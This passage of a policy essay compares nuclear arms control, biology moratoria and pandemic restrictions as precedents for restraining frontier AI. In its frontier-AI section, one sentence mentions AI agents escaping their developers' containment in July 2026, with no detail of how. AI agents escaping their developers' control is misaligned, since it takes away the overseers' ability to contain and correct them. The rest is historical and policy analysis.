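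American officials weren't very afraid of a race either, because they expected to win it. Many thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb soon. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. American commanders also wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, where Soviet troops far outnumbered their own. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

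Goodwill could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Inspections would also have let outsiders into a closed dictatorship.

So the evidence fits every explanation for the plan's failure except clumsy diplomacy. The leaders did not fear a race enough, the terms were unequal, and nobody could check compliance safely. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation, and a single failure with so many sufficient causes can't show which mattered most. The later treaties are more useful for that, because only some of these obstacles remained by then.

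### From fallout to a test ban

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Its nearest successor, the IAEA, opened in 1957 with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Nuclear history in the thirty years after the IAEA opened supports that suggestion.

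On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, not the roughly 6 million its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside would add almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth. Testing was now harming people in peacetime in the countries that did it.

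A treaty still took nine years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a formal agreement, and the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. Talks on banning all tests broke down over underground tests, which scientists could not always distinguish from earthquakes using seismographs. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

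The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, but it did not settle that argument. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests and covered only the places where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Fear may well explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a treaty that year, but not why they excluded underground tests, which the limits of detection can explain. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union at the time, so the two sides did not need equal arsenals to reach an agreement.

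The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had in the open. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the air, China until 1980.

The table sets out this treaty and the three most important for the rest of the story.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | What each side gained |
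|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | From a distance, with air samples, seismographs and satellites | Both got less fallout and an obstacle to new nuclear powers. The Americans could keep their technical lead by testing underground, and the Soviets kept inspectors out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five countries that had tested them by 1967 | IAEA inspectors audit nuclear material in countries without the bomb | The superpowers kept the bomb from others, above all West Germany. Countries without it got some assurance about their neighbours, help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks |
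| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | All American and Soviet missiles launched from the ground with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Each side declared its missiles, and the other's inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles' destruction | Western Europe no longer faced Soviet SS-20 missiles, and the Soviet Union no longer faced American Pershing II missiles that could arrive within minutes |
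| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear forces, to 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Each could plan its forces without guessing at the other's |

### An unequal treaty that most countries signed

Hatz reports that RAND's researchers conclude from the Soviet refusal that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this lesson, because it locked in the lead of five countries and nearly every other country eventually joined.

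Many of these countries could accept unequal terms because they were never going to compete with the superpowers. Some relied on an American or Soviet promise of protection, and others mainly wanted to be sure that their neighbours would not build a bomb. The Soviet Union in 1946, by contrast, was a great power with its own bomb programme, and the United States was its most likely enemy. A treaty can apparently favour the leading powers heavily over everyone else, as long as the leading powers can accept how it treats them relative to each other.

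The checks were also weaker than they looked, because for two decades inspectors mostly audited the material that governments had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, but its large secret programme was discovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA has since gained wider access in countries that agree to it.

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to allow foreign inspectors on its territory, which Stalin had refused to do. By then it had thousands of long-range warheads, many of them on submarines. Learning the location of a missile base would no longer have let the United States disarm the country, whereas finding its few nuclear plants in 1946 might have. The superpowers' ability to destroy each other had made inspection much safer for both. The explanation from fear and the explanation from checking are therefore linked.

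Both conditions had existed since about the late 1960s, and mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible from then on, but Soviet leaders kept refusing inspections. The 1970s treaties on long-range missiles therefore relied on satellites for verification. Inspectors got in only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to open up the country to do so, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. Western leaders had faced years of mass protest, including from the Nuclear Freeze movement in the United States.

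### How much the treaties achieved

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. In late 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The global number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to roughly 12,000.

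Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline for judging these results, because he was trying to win support for a test ban and his figure was closer to a list of countries that could build a bomb than to a forecast of which would. A fair test would compare the nine with the number there would have been without the treaties, which nobody knows. Still, according to Röhrlich, several leading figures in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading at all, so the results were better than they expected. She also rejects the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread, and Britain, France and China all built their bombs afterwards.

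Alliances probably did more than the treaty to restrain the countries that could most easily have built a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry and the scientists, and both relied on American protection. Cost and American pressure also mattered, as the Foreign Affairs essay argues. Military force has a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more effort into its secret programme.

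The treaty's effect is also hard to measure, because a government that doesn't want a bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build one. But the treaty gave powerful states a specific commitment to demand. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while the United States was pressing the country to drop plans for a French plant to extract plutonium. The rule alone would have meant little to a determined government, but because most countries accepted it, alliances and pressure were easier to use. Their separate contributions seem impossible to quantify.

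Most of the fall in warheads came after the Cold War, when both sides had stopped wanting such large arsenals. In 1991 the first President Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. For long-range weapons, which both sides already wanted to cut, treaties set a timetable and let each side see that the other was keeping to it. This may have made the cuts faster and harder to reverse.

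Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no treaty explains why. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union gave up in Afghanistan, without using one against opponents who had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint partly to a taboo, a shared sense that using the bomb is unthinkable whatever its military value. Other reasons probably contributed, since both opponents had powerful backers and fighters in jungles or mountains are poor targets. The taboo is evidence that a norm can restrain armies in wartime, but it did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

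### The part played by luck

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. Their crews didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of using it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing it.

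On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, since radar would have shown no missiles, but relations between the two countries were so bad that month that nobody can be sure.

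Neither incident proves that a war was minutes away. But if there were ten such incidents during the Cold War and each had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60 percent. At 20 percent each, it would be about 11 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it would be rash to credit arms control alone with humanity's survival. A treaty can also achieve its drafters' aims and still leave most of the danger in place. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were both in force in 1983, and neither could have prevented Petrov's false alarm.

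### Arms control in late 2026

Much of the arms control system built since 1963 is gone. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile it banned. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in decades, no treaty limited the number of American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

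In September 2026, Daryl Kimball reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China were all trying to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. China had never accepted a limit on the number of its weapons, and its growing arsenal makes an agreement between the United States and Russia less useful to either. Glaser had already told American physicists in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025) that the number of nuclear weapons was rising for the first time since the Cold War. This was true of warheads ready for military use. The total, which includes retired warheads, was still falling slowly because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones.

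AI is now a subject of nuclear arms control. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But governments have not agreed on what that means in practice, and the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to enforce it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in force. Both place few limits on the great powers, which can still test underground under the first and keep their weapons under the second. The treaties that have ended limited the great powers' own forces. They lasted between 15 and 31 years, which would be short for a permanent danger.

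### What was missing in 1946

In each successful case, leaders on both sides expected to lose something if they did nothing, whether from fallout, new nuclear powers or missiles that could strike within minutes. In 1946, Stalin did not expect to lose from an arms race, and neither did many American officials. The public was frightened but took no part in the negotiations.

The superpowers also agreed only to limits they could check without exposing themselves to attack. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, and the 1987 treaty admitted inspectors who could no longer do much harm. The 1946 plans depended on international ownership of an entire industry or, in Gromyko's version, on trust in a promise. No later treaty required a superpower to give up its main means of defence. In 1946 the United States would have had to do so, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance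 of catching up.

The superpowers were able to agree on nuclear controls while they were still hostile to each other. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could also agree without having equal arsenals, as long as each felt safe enough with its own.

This record is only moderately encouraging for people who want to stop superintelligence. None of these treaties kept a superpower from getting a weapon it wanted. The superpowers agreed to limits after both had the bomb, partly because both had it. If a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues fear, the United States and China would have to agree at the stage where the 1946 negotiators failed.

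## Whether biologists and states gave up research they wanted

Unlike the superpowers, biologists have sometimes stopped research early, with only a letter in a journal. Like other cases of people giving up a technology, these are weak precedents for restricting AI unless the people who stopped wanted the research.

### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it was dangerous to people. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor called Berg to object. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but he dropped the experiment a few months later after talking to colleagues. He gave up little, because according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time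 and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), he went on with a related experiment that interested him more and helped win him a Nobel Prize.

By 1973 other Californian scientists had found an easy way to splice DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until a conference could assess them. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Biologists badly wanted to use the technique. Weeks before the letter, the New York Times had described how bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics.

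The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the danger, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The least dangerous experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks and a shower on the way out. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

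Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both had helped to organize Asilomar, and nobody had audited the laboratories, but the claim is plausible for university biologists. The leaders of the field had signed the letter, so they were stopping their own work as well as other people's. NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Biologists also gave up little by pausing, because everyone knew that a conference was coming and that rivals were waiting too.

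NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Scientists had done millions of them without any documented harm to public health, and Berg and Singer accepted that the people who had seen no danger in 1974 were right. So this was a false alarm, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time. It also shows that needless restrictions can end. NIH could amend its guidelines without Congress, which had considered several bills and passed none. The scientists who wanted looser rules also advised NIH on them. A restriction whose opponents had less influence might have lasted longer.

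Competition for money soon made restraint harder. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. The application didn't break the moratorium, but Stanford was claiming the technique while its own scientists were urging others to go slowly with it, and Berg worried that the news would disrupt Asilomar. In 1976 Boyer co-founded the company Genentech, and several teams raced to clone the insulin gene.

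One team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists discovered the breach in February 1977, kept working with the results for about a month before stopping, and eventually destroyed the clones. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". A Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals because the NIH rules were aimed at natural DNA, and it won the race in 1978. This method was legal and probably safer, so the rules arguably did some good even when companies were trying to avoid them. But by then the rules only affected how the research was done and did not hold it back.

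### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of genetically engineering people or using the technique in weapons. He called the technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organizers left this out.

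They also left out some of their critics. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but decided against it. Nobody from his organization, Science for the People, attended. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that the American debate afterwards shifted from whether to engineer human beings to laboratory safety and who should regulate it.

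Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately kept the agenda narrow because time was short and human engineering was too speculative to discuss. That defence is fair for human engineering, which was more than forty years away, but much weaker for weapons. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and it is hard to believe that its scientists stopped because of an American letter. If they continued, the moratorium was universal only among people who published their work.

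### A weapons ban without inspectors

In the late 1960s the United States had a large biological arsenal. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded germs into bombs and spray tanks. The United States treated the lethal weapons as a deterrent against a similar attack. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the whole programme except defensive research, without asking for anything in return.

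The United States probably did not want biological weapons much. The National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary", according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The foundation is not a neutral source on Nixon, but it has no obvious reason to understate what he gave up. The germs spoiled, so the Army had to replace them every year, and nuclear weapons were a far better deterrent. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whose friendship with Henry Kissinger helped to bring about the decision to renounce them, had written in 1968 that it would be "lunacy" even to threaten to use biological weapons. A powerful country also gains when everyone renounces a cheap weapon that weaker countries could build.

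The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectors. According to a summary of Zilinskas (2016), *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders secretly decided between 1969 and 1971 to expand their programme with a second generation of weapons based on genetic engineering. They signed the convention soon afterwards, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

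In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Even Meselson found that explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and helped show that the victims had been downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A major power had therefore broken the treaty for well over a decade, and even a fatal accident hadn't settled whether it was doing so.

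Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans had never stopped developing biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to check. Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected it, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators. Biological weapons are harder to inspect than missiles, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment.

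The Convention strengthened a norm, and as far as anyone knows, most countries have no biological weapons, but most of them probably never wanted any. The country that did want them signed the treaty and continued its weapons program, so the treaty is poor evidence that a promise alone can restrain a determined rival.

### The gene-edited children

The other subject that Baltimore had ruled out came up again in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. All three can pass the changes on to their own children.

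Rules against He Jiankui's work already existed. A European convention bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022), the ban was then almost 25 years old. China had not joined the convention, but He Jiankui had violated Chinese guidelines. Scientists around the world condemned him. He lost his job and spent three years in prison, and China changed its law. Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* reports that scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium in March 2019, and that NIH supported it.

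Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The punishment may have deterred others, but few people have a strong reason to try, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose one without it. In 1995, Berg and Singer already doubted that heritable genetic changes would have much medical value.

Demand for heritable editing may now be growing. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on it, and they repeated the call in November because companies were trying to make the practice seem normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). He Jiankui is out of prison and researching gene editing again, without support from the Chinese government, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025). The norm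 against heritable editing may also be weaker than the outrage suggested. BioEdge's *WHO gives in-principle endorsement to human genome editing* argues that the World Health Organization's reports after the scandal condemned He Jiankui's methods but did not rule out heritable editing in principle. If so, many supporters of the ban want only to wait, and the ban could erode as the technique becomes safer.

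### Paying for gain-of-function research

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries people makes pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. Its defenders say that it helps them recognize dangerous natural strains and prepare vaccines, while its critics fear that it will start a pandemic. The scientists who do this research want to continue, so it tests whether biologists will give up work they value.

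Leading influenza researchers stopped voluntarily once, in January 2012, after experiments on bird flu had caused alarm. They announced a 60-day pause, which lasted about a year, and went back to work in countries that had settled their rules for the research. As at Asilomar, they expected to start again.

Funders imposed the later halts. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Three years later the first Trump administration replaced this ban with a review of each project's risks and benefits, as Fierce Biotech reports in *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*.

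In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension and a permanent policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025), and the policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. By then, some scientists had already waited more than a year for rules on whether they could continue. Until federal agencies have the new reviews running, the suspension also covers research that might turn out to be acceptable.

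The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Borderline projects need approval from an independent review body. Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, but this policy depends on what an experiment might produce, so it relies heavily on scientists' own judgement. Scientists must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases where they say it doesn't. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until January 2027 to write the requirements into grants and contracts.

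The policy can make many American scientists stop dangerous research, but its power comes almost entirely from federal grants. An institution that takes federal money has to report dangerous work even when somebody else pays for it, while a private laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Laboratories abroad that don't use American money can carry on.

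### Mirror life

In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which several of them had once hoped to make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would be built from the opposite set. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread almost unchecked.

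Official bodies have moved cautiously since then. Scientists at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no major scientific body had immediately imposed a moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as a possible step toward regulation. The firmest step so far is in the American policy of July 2026, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal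 money.

Scientists are holding back from creating mirror life before anyone is able to, which is the kind of restraint campaigners want for superintelligence. But those who signed the warning gave up only a distant ambition with few known uses, and nobody has yet stopped when one step from success. Drug developers are interested in mirror molecules because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make those without a living mirror cell.

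That may change. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that it could arrive within a few decades. They think someone who rejects the warnings might try to make it, as might someone who believes they could control the organism or use it as a weapon. They oppose waiting to see how the science develops, because there would be few reliable early signs and it might be too late to contain even the first organism made.

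They also want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. This advice makes sense here, though it would be strange in an ordinary arms race. In the game of two powers racing to superintelligence, each was tempted to race because a lone winner gained something. If winning a race to mirror life is worthless and every attempt adds to the danger, each side does best to hold back, whatever the other does. Neither then has to trust its rival, although each still has reason to fear a rival who misunderstands the danger.

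### How frontier AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the five biological cases. Its judgements about incentives are rough.

| | What people stood to gain | Who could do it | Who controlled the money | How others could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | A great deal: discoveries, prizes and soon drugs | A fast-growing number of university laboratories, then companies | Mostly NIH, until investors arrived | Publications and gossip |
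| Biological weapons | Little for the United States, more in the eyes of Soviet leaders | Any country with a competent drug industry | Governments, often in secret | Barely: through defectors and accidents |
| Heritable gene editing | Little so far, perhaps profits later | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Public funders, who mostly refuse, and private investors | Easily if someone announces a birth, otherwise with difficulty |
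| Gain-of-function research | Publications, and possibly better vaccines | A limited number of specialized laboratories | Largely governments | Publications, written declarations and audits |
| Mirror life | Scientific prestige and little else | Nobody yet, perhaps many laboratories later | Mostly public and charitable funders | Few reliable early signs |
| Frontier AI | Enormous profits and perhaps military power | A handful of companies, more as costs fall | Mostly private companies and investors | Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms and copied models are not |

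The small number of companies is the feature of AI that favours restraint. Suppose each organization able to break a ban has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey for thirty years is about 86 percent with five such organizations and about 5 percent with a hundred. How much this difference matters depends on the harm one violation does. He Jiankui's violation directly affected three children, so a norm that fails once in several decades may be good enough for gene editing. Such a norm would be useless against a mirror bacterium or the kind of superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear.

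AI compares least favorably with genetic engineering on funding. Vermeer's genetic engineering model worked partly because NIH paid for most of the research and could enforce scientists' norms, and no public body has similar power over the leading AI companies. These companies' incentives resemble Genentech's more than those Berg had in 1974. If a government restricted one way of training AI, companies would probably look for another that the rule didn't cover, and that method might not be safer.

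Biologists could also resume their research quickly because they had weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories. AI developers have nothing as dependable, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. A pause in AI with a fixed end date would be easier to agree on, as it was for Berg, but developers might reach that date without knowing how to continue safely.

The scientists who had hoped to create mirror life gave it up after concluding that it could be catastrophic. They had little to gain from a living mirror cell, and no competitor was close to making one. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk have kept developing AI. They expect large benefits if it turns out well, and each has reason to think that the others would continue even if one company stopped.

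## Whether pandemic restrictions worked and what they cost

The moratorium on gene splicing needed the cooperation of a few hundred biologists, whereas in March and April 2020 governments restricted the movement, schooling and work of billions of people, most of whom complied. People still disagree about whether the restrictions saved enough lives to justify the harm they did, largely because nobody knows what the public would have done without orders.

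The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker is the main record of how fast governments acted. It covers 185 countries, according to *Restricting Human Movement During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. More than a hundred students and staff at Oxford University collected the rules from news reports and government announcements. They combined some of them into a Stringency Index, which runs from 0 to 100. *Differential impact of government lockdown policies on reducing air pollution levels* explains that the index is the average of nine equally weighted measures. Eight are restrictions on schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, leaving home, travel within the country and travel abroad. The ninth is whether the government ran a public information campaign.

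*Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) puts the average score for the strictness of restrictions between 16 March and 15 April 2020 at 76 in Europe and 74 in the United States. Almost every country closed its schools. Governments also acted early in their own epidemics. No European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one Covid-19 death per million when its score passed 60. Even Sweden, known for its light rules, tightened them quickly. Its Oxford score, given in *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response*, rose from 22 on 16 March, when Denmark's was 66, to 65 by 15 April, slightly above Finland's.

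The index is a rough guide to what people experienced. An information campaign counts for as much as an order to stay at home, and a government that only gave advice could still score 44. The researchers took half a point off a measure's score if it applied to only part of a country. *HIV policy legacies, pandemic preparedness and policy effort to address COVID-19* notes that they also counted missing information as zero, which could make a poorly documented government look lax. The index doesn't measure whether the police enforced the rules, whether people obeyed them or what they cost. The makers of a rival database of nearly 50,000 measures complain in *Open data for COVID-19 policy analysis and mapping* that much research looked only at social distancing.

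### American cities in 1918

Before 2020, much of the evidence for non-pharmaceutical interventions (ways of fighting an epidemic without drugs or vaccines) came from the influenza of 1918. The historian Howard Markel led the best-known study, published in 2007. *The influenza of 1918* reports that his team compared the use of school closures, bans on public gatherings, and isolation of sick people and quarantine of their contacts in 43 American cities between September 1918 and February 1919. Cities that acted sooner tended to have lower death rates. The correlation between a city's delay and its total death rate was 0.37, so timing accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how the cities ranked.

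That association is real but modest, and historians and doctors have questioned both the data and the explanation for it. Barry (2007), in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, questioned the accuracy of the historical record for those two cities. Many victims of the 1918 influenza died of bacterial pneumonia that followed it, and *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* suggests that the measures may have worked mainly by keeping influenza patients away from those bacteria. If so, the 1918 results are weaker evidence that similar measures would work against a coronavirus.

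Most cities in 1918 kept their measures for only two to eight weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, and cities that relaxed early often had a second wave. Cities with a mild first wave tended to have a worse second one, because more of their people were still susceptible, so part of the benefit was delay. Delay was more useful in 2020, because vaccines became available from that December. But schools in 1918 closed for only a few weeks, so their experience can't show whether year-long closures made sense.

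### A model of Europe's first wave

The most influential early estimate of the effect of Covid-19 restrictions came from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who studied 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020. They used daily deaths to estimate infections, and then estimated how far R fell after each government measure. R is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and an epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They compared the result with a hypothetical epidemic in which no measure had reduced R.

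One study concluded that pandemic restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million, and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81 percent. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state used the study in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The crucial assumption was that R changed only when a government introduced a measure. If frightened people had started staying at home a few days earlier, the model would have attributed the resulting fall in R to the measure. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that R also falls when people change their behaviour voluntarily and as the virus runs out of people to infect. The figure of 3.1 million also assumes that, without the measures, people would have carried on as normal while millions died. It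 makes more sense as an estimate of the combined effect of orders, advice and fear.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, reran the model but let R vary smoothly. In their results, infections peaked before the lockdowns. The timing of deaths in Britain also suggests this. Deaths had peaked by 10 April, and people who died had typically caught the virus about 23 days earlier, so infections probably peaked around 18 March, before the prime minister announced the lockdown on 23 March.

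Even if R was already below 1, a lockdown could still have saved many lives. If R stays constant below 1, each infection leads to R/(1 − R) further infections in total. That is nine at an R of 0.9 and about two at 0.68. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that R in England was 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown. If caution and advice alone would have held it at 0.9, the lockdown prevented about three-quarters of the infections still to come. Nobody knows what R would have been without the lockdown, so the date of the peak can't show whether the lockdown worked.

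### Orders and caution in America

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of people's own caution. American states and counties issued orders on different dates, so the economists could compare visits to similar businesses on either side of a border when only one side was under an order. People on both sides had much the same reasons to be afraid. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. People went out less as local deaths rose. *Impact of COVID-19 Containment Measures on Unemployment* notes that the orders mainly moved shoppers from non-essential to essential businesses.

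This is the best evidence that fear caused most of the change in people's behavior, though it has limits. An order in one county may have alarmed people in the next, which would make the order's effect look too small. Shopping trips are also only one way to spread a virus. Studies of infections found larger effects. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites one in which new cases fell by 30 percent within a week of a county's order and another in which they fell by 37 percent after fifteen days. But recorded cases depend on how many people get tested. Many orders also arrived just as people were becoming frightened, so fear may have caused some of the measured drop.

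Voluntary caution was also easier for people who could afford to stop work. In a South African survey, 42 percent of people who had been working before the first lockdown stopped during it, and about half of those expected to go back within four weeks. *Economic shocks, health, and social protection* reports that 89 percent of those expecting to return said the lockdown itself had stopped them from working, while fewer than 1 percent named Covid-19. The law mattered more to these workers than to American shoppers.

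### The disputed meta-analysis

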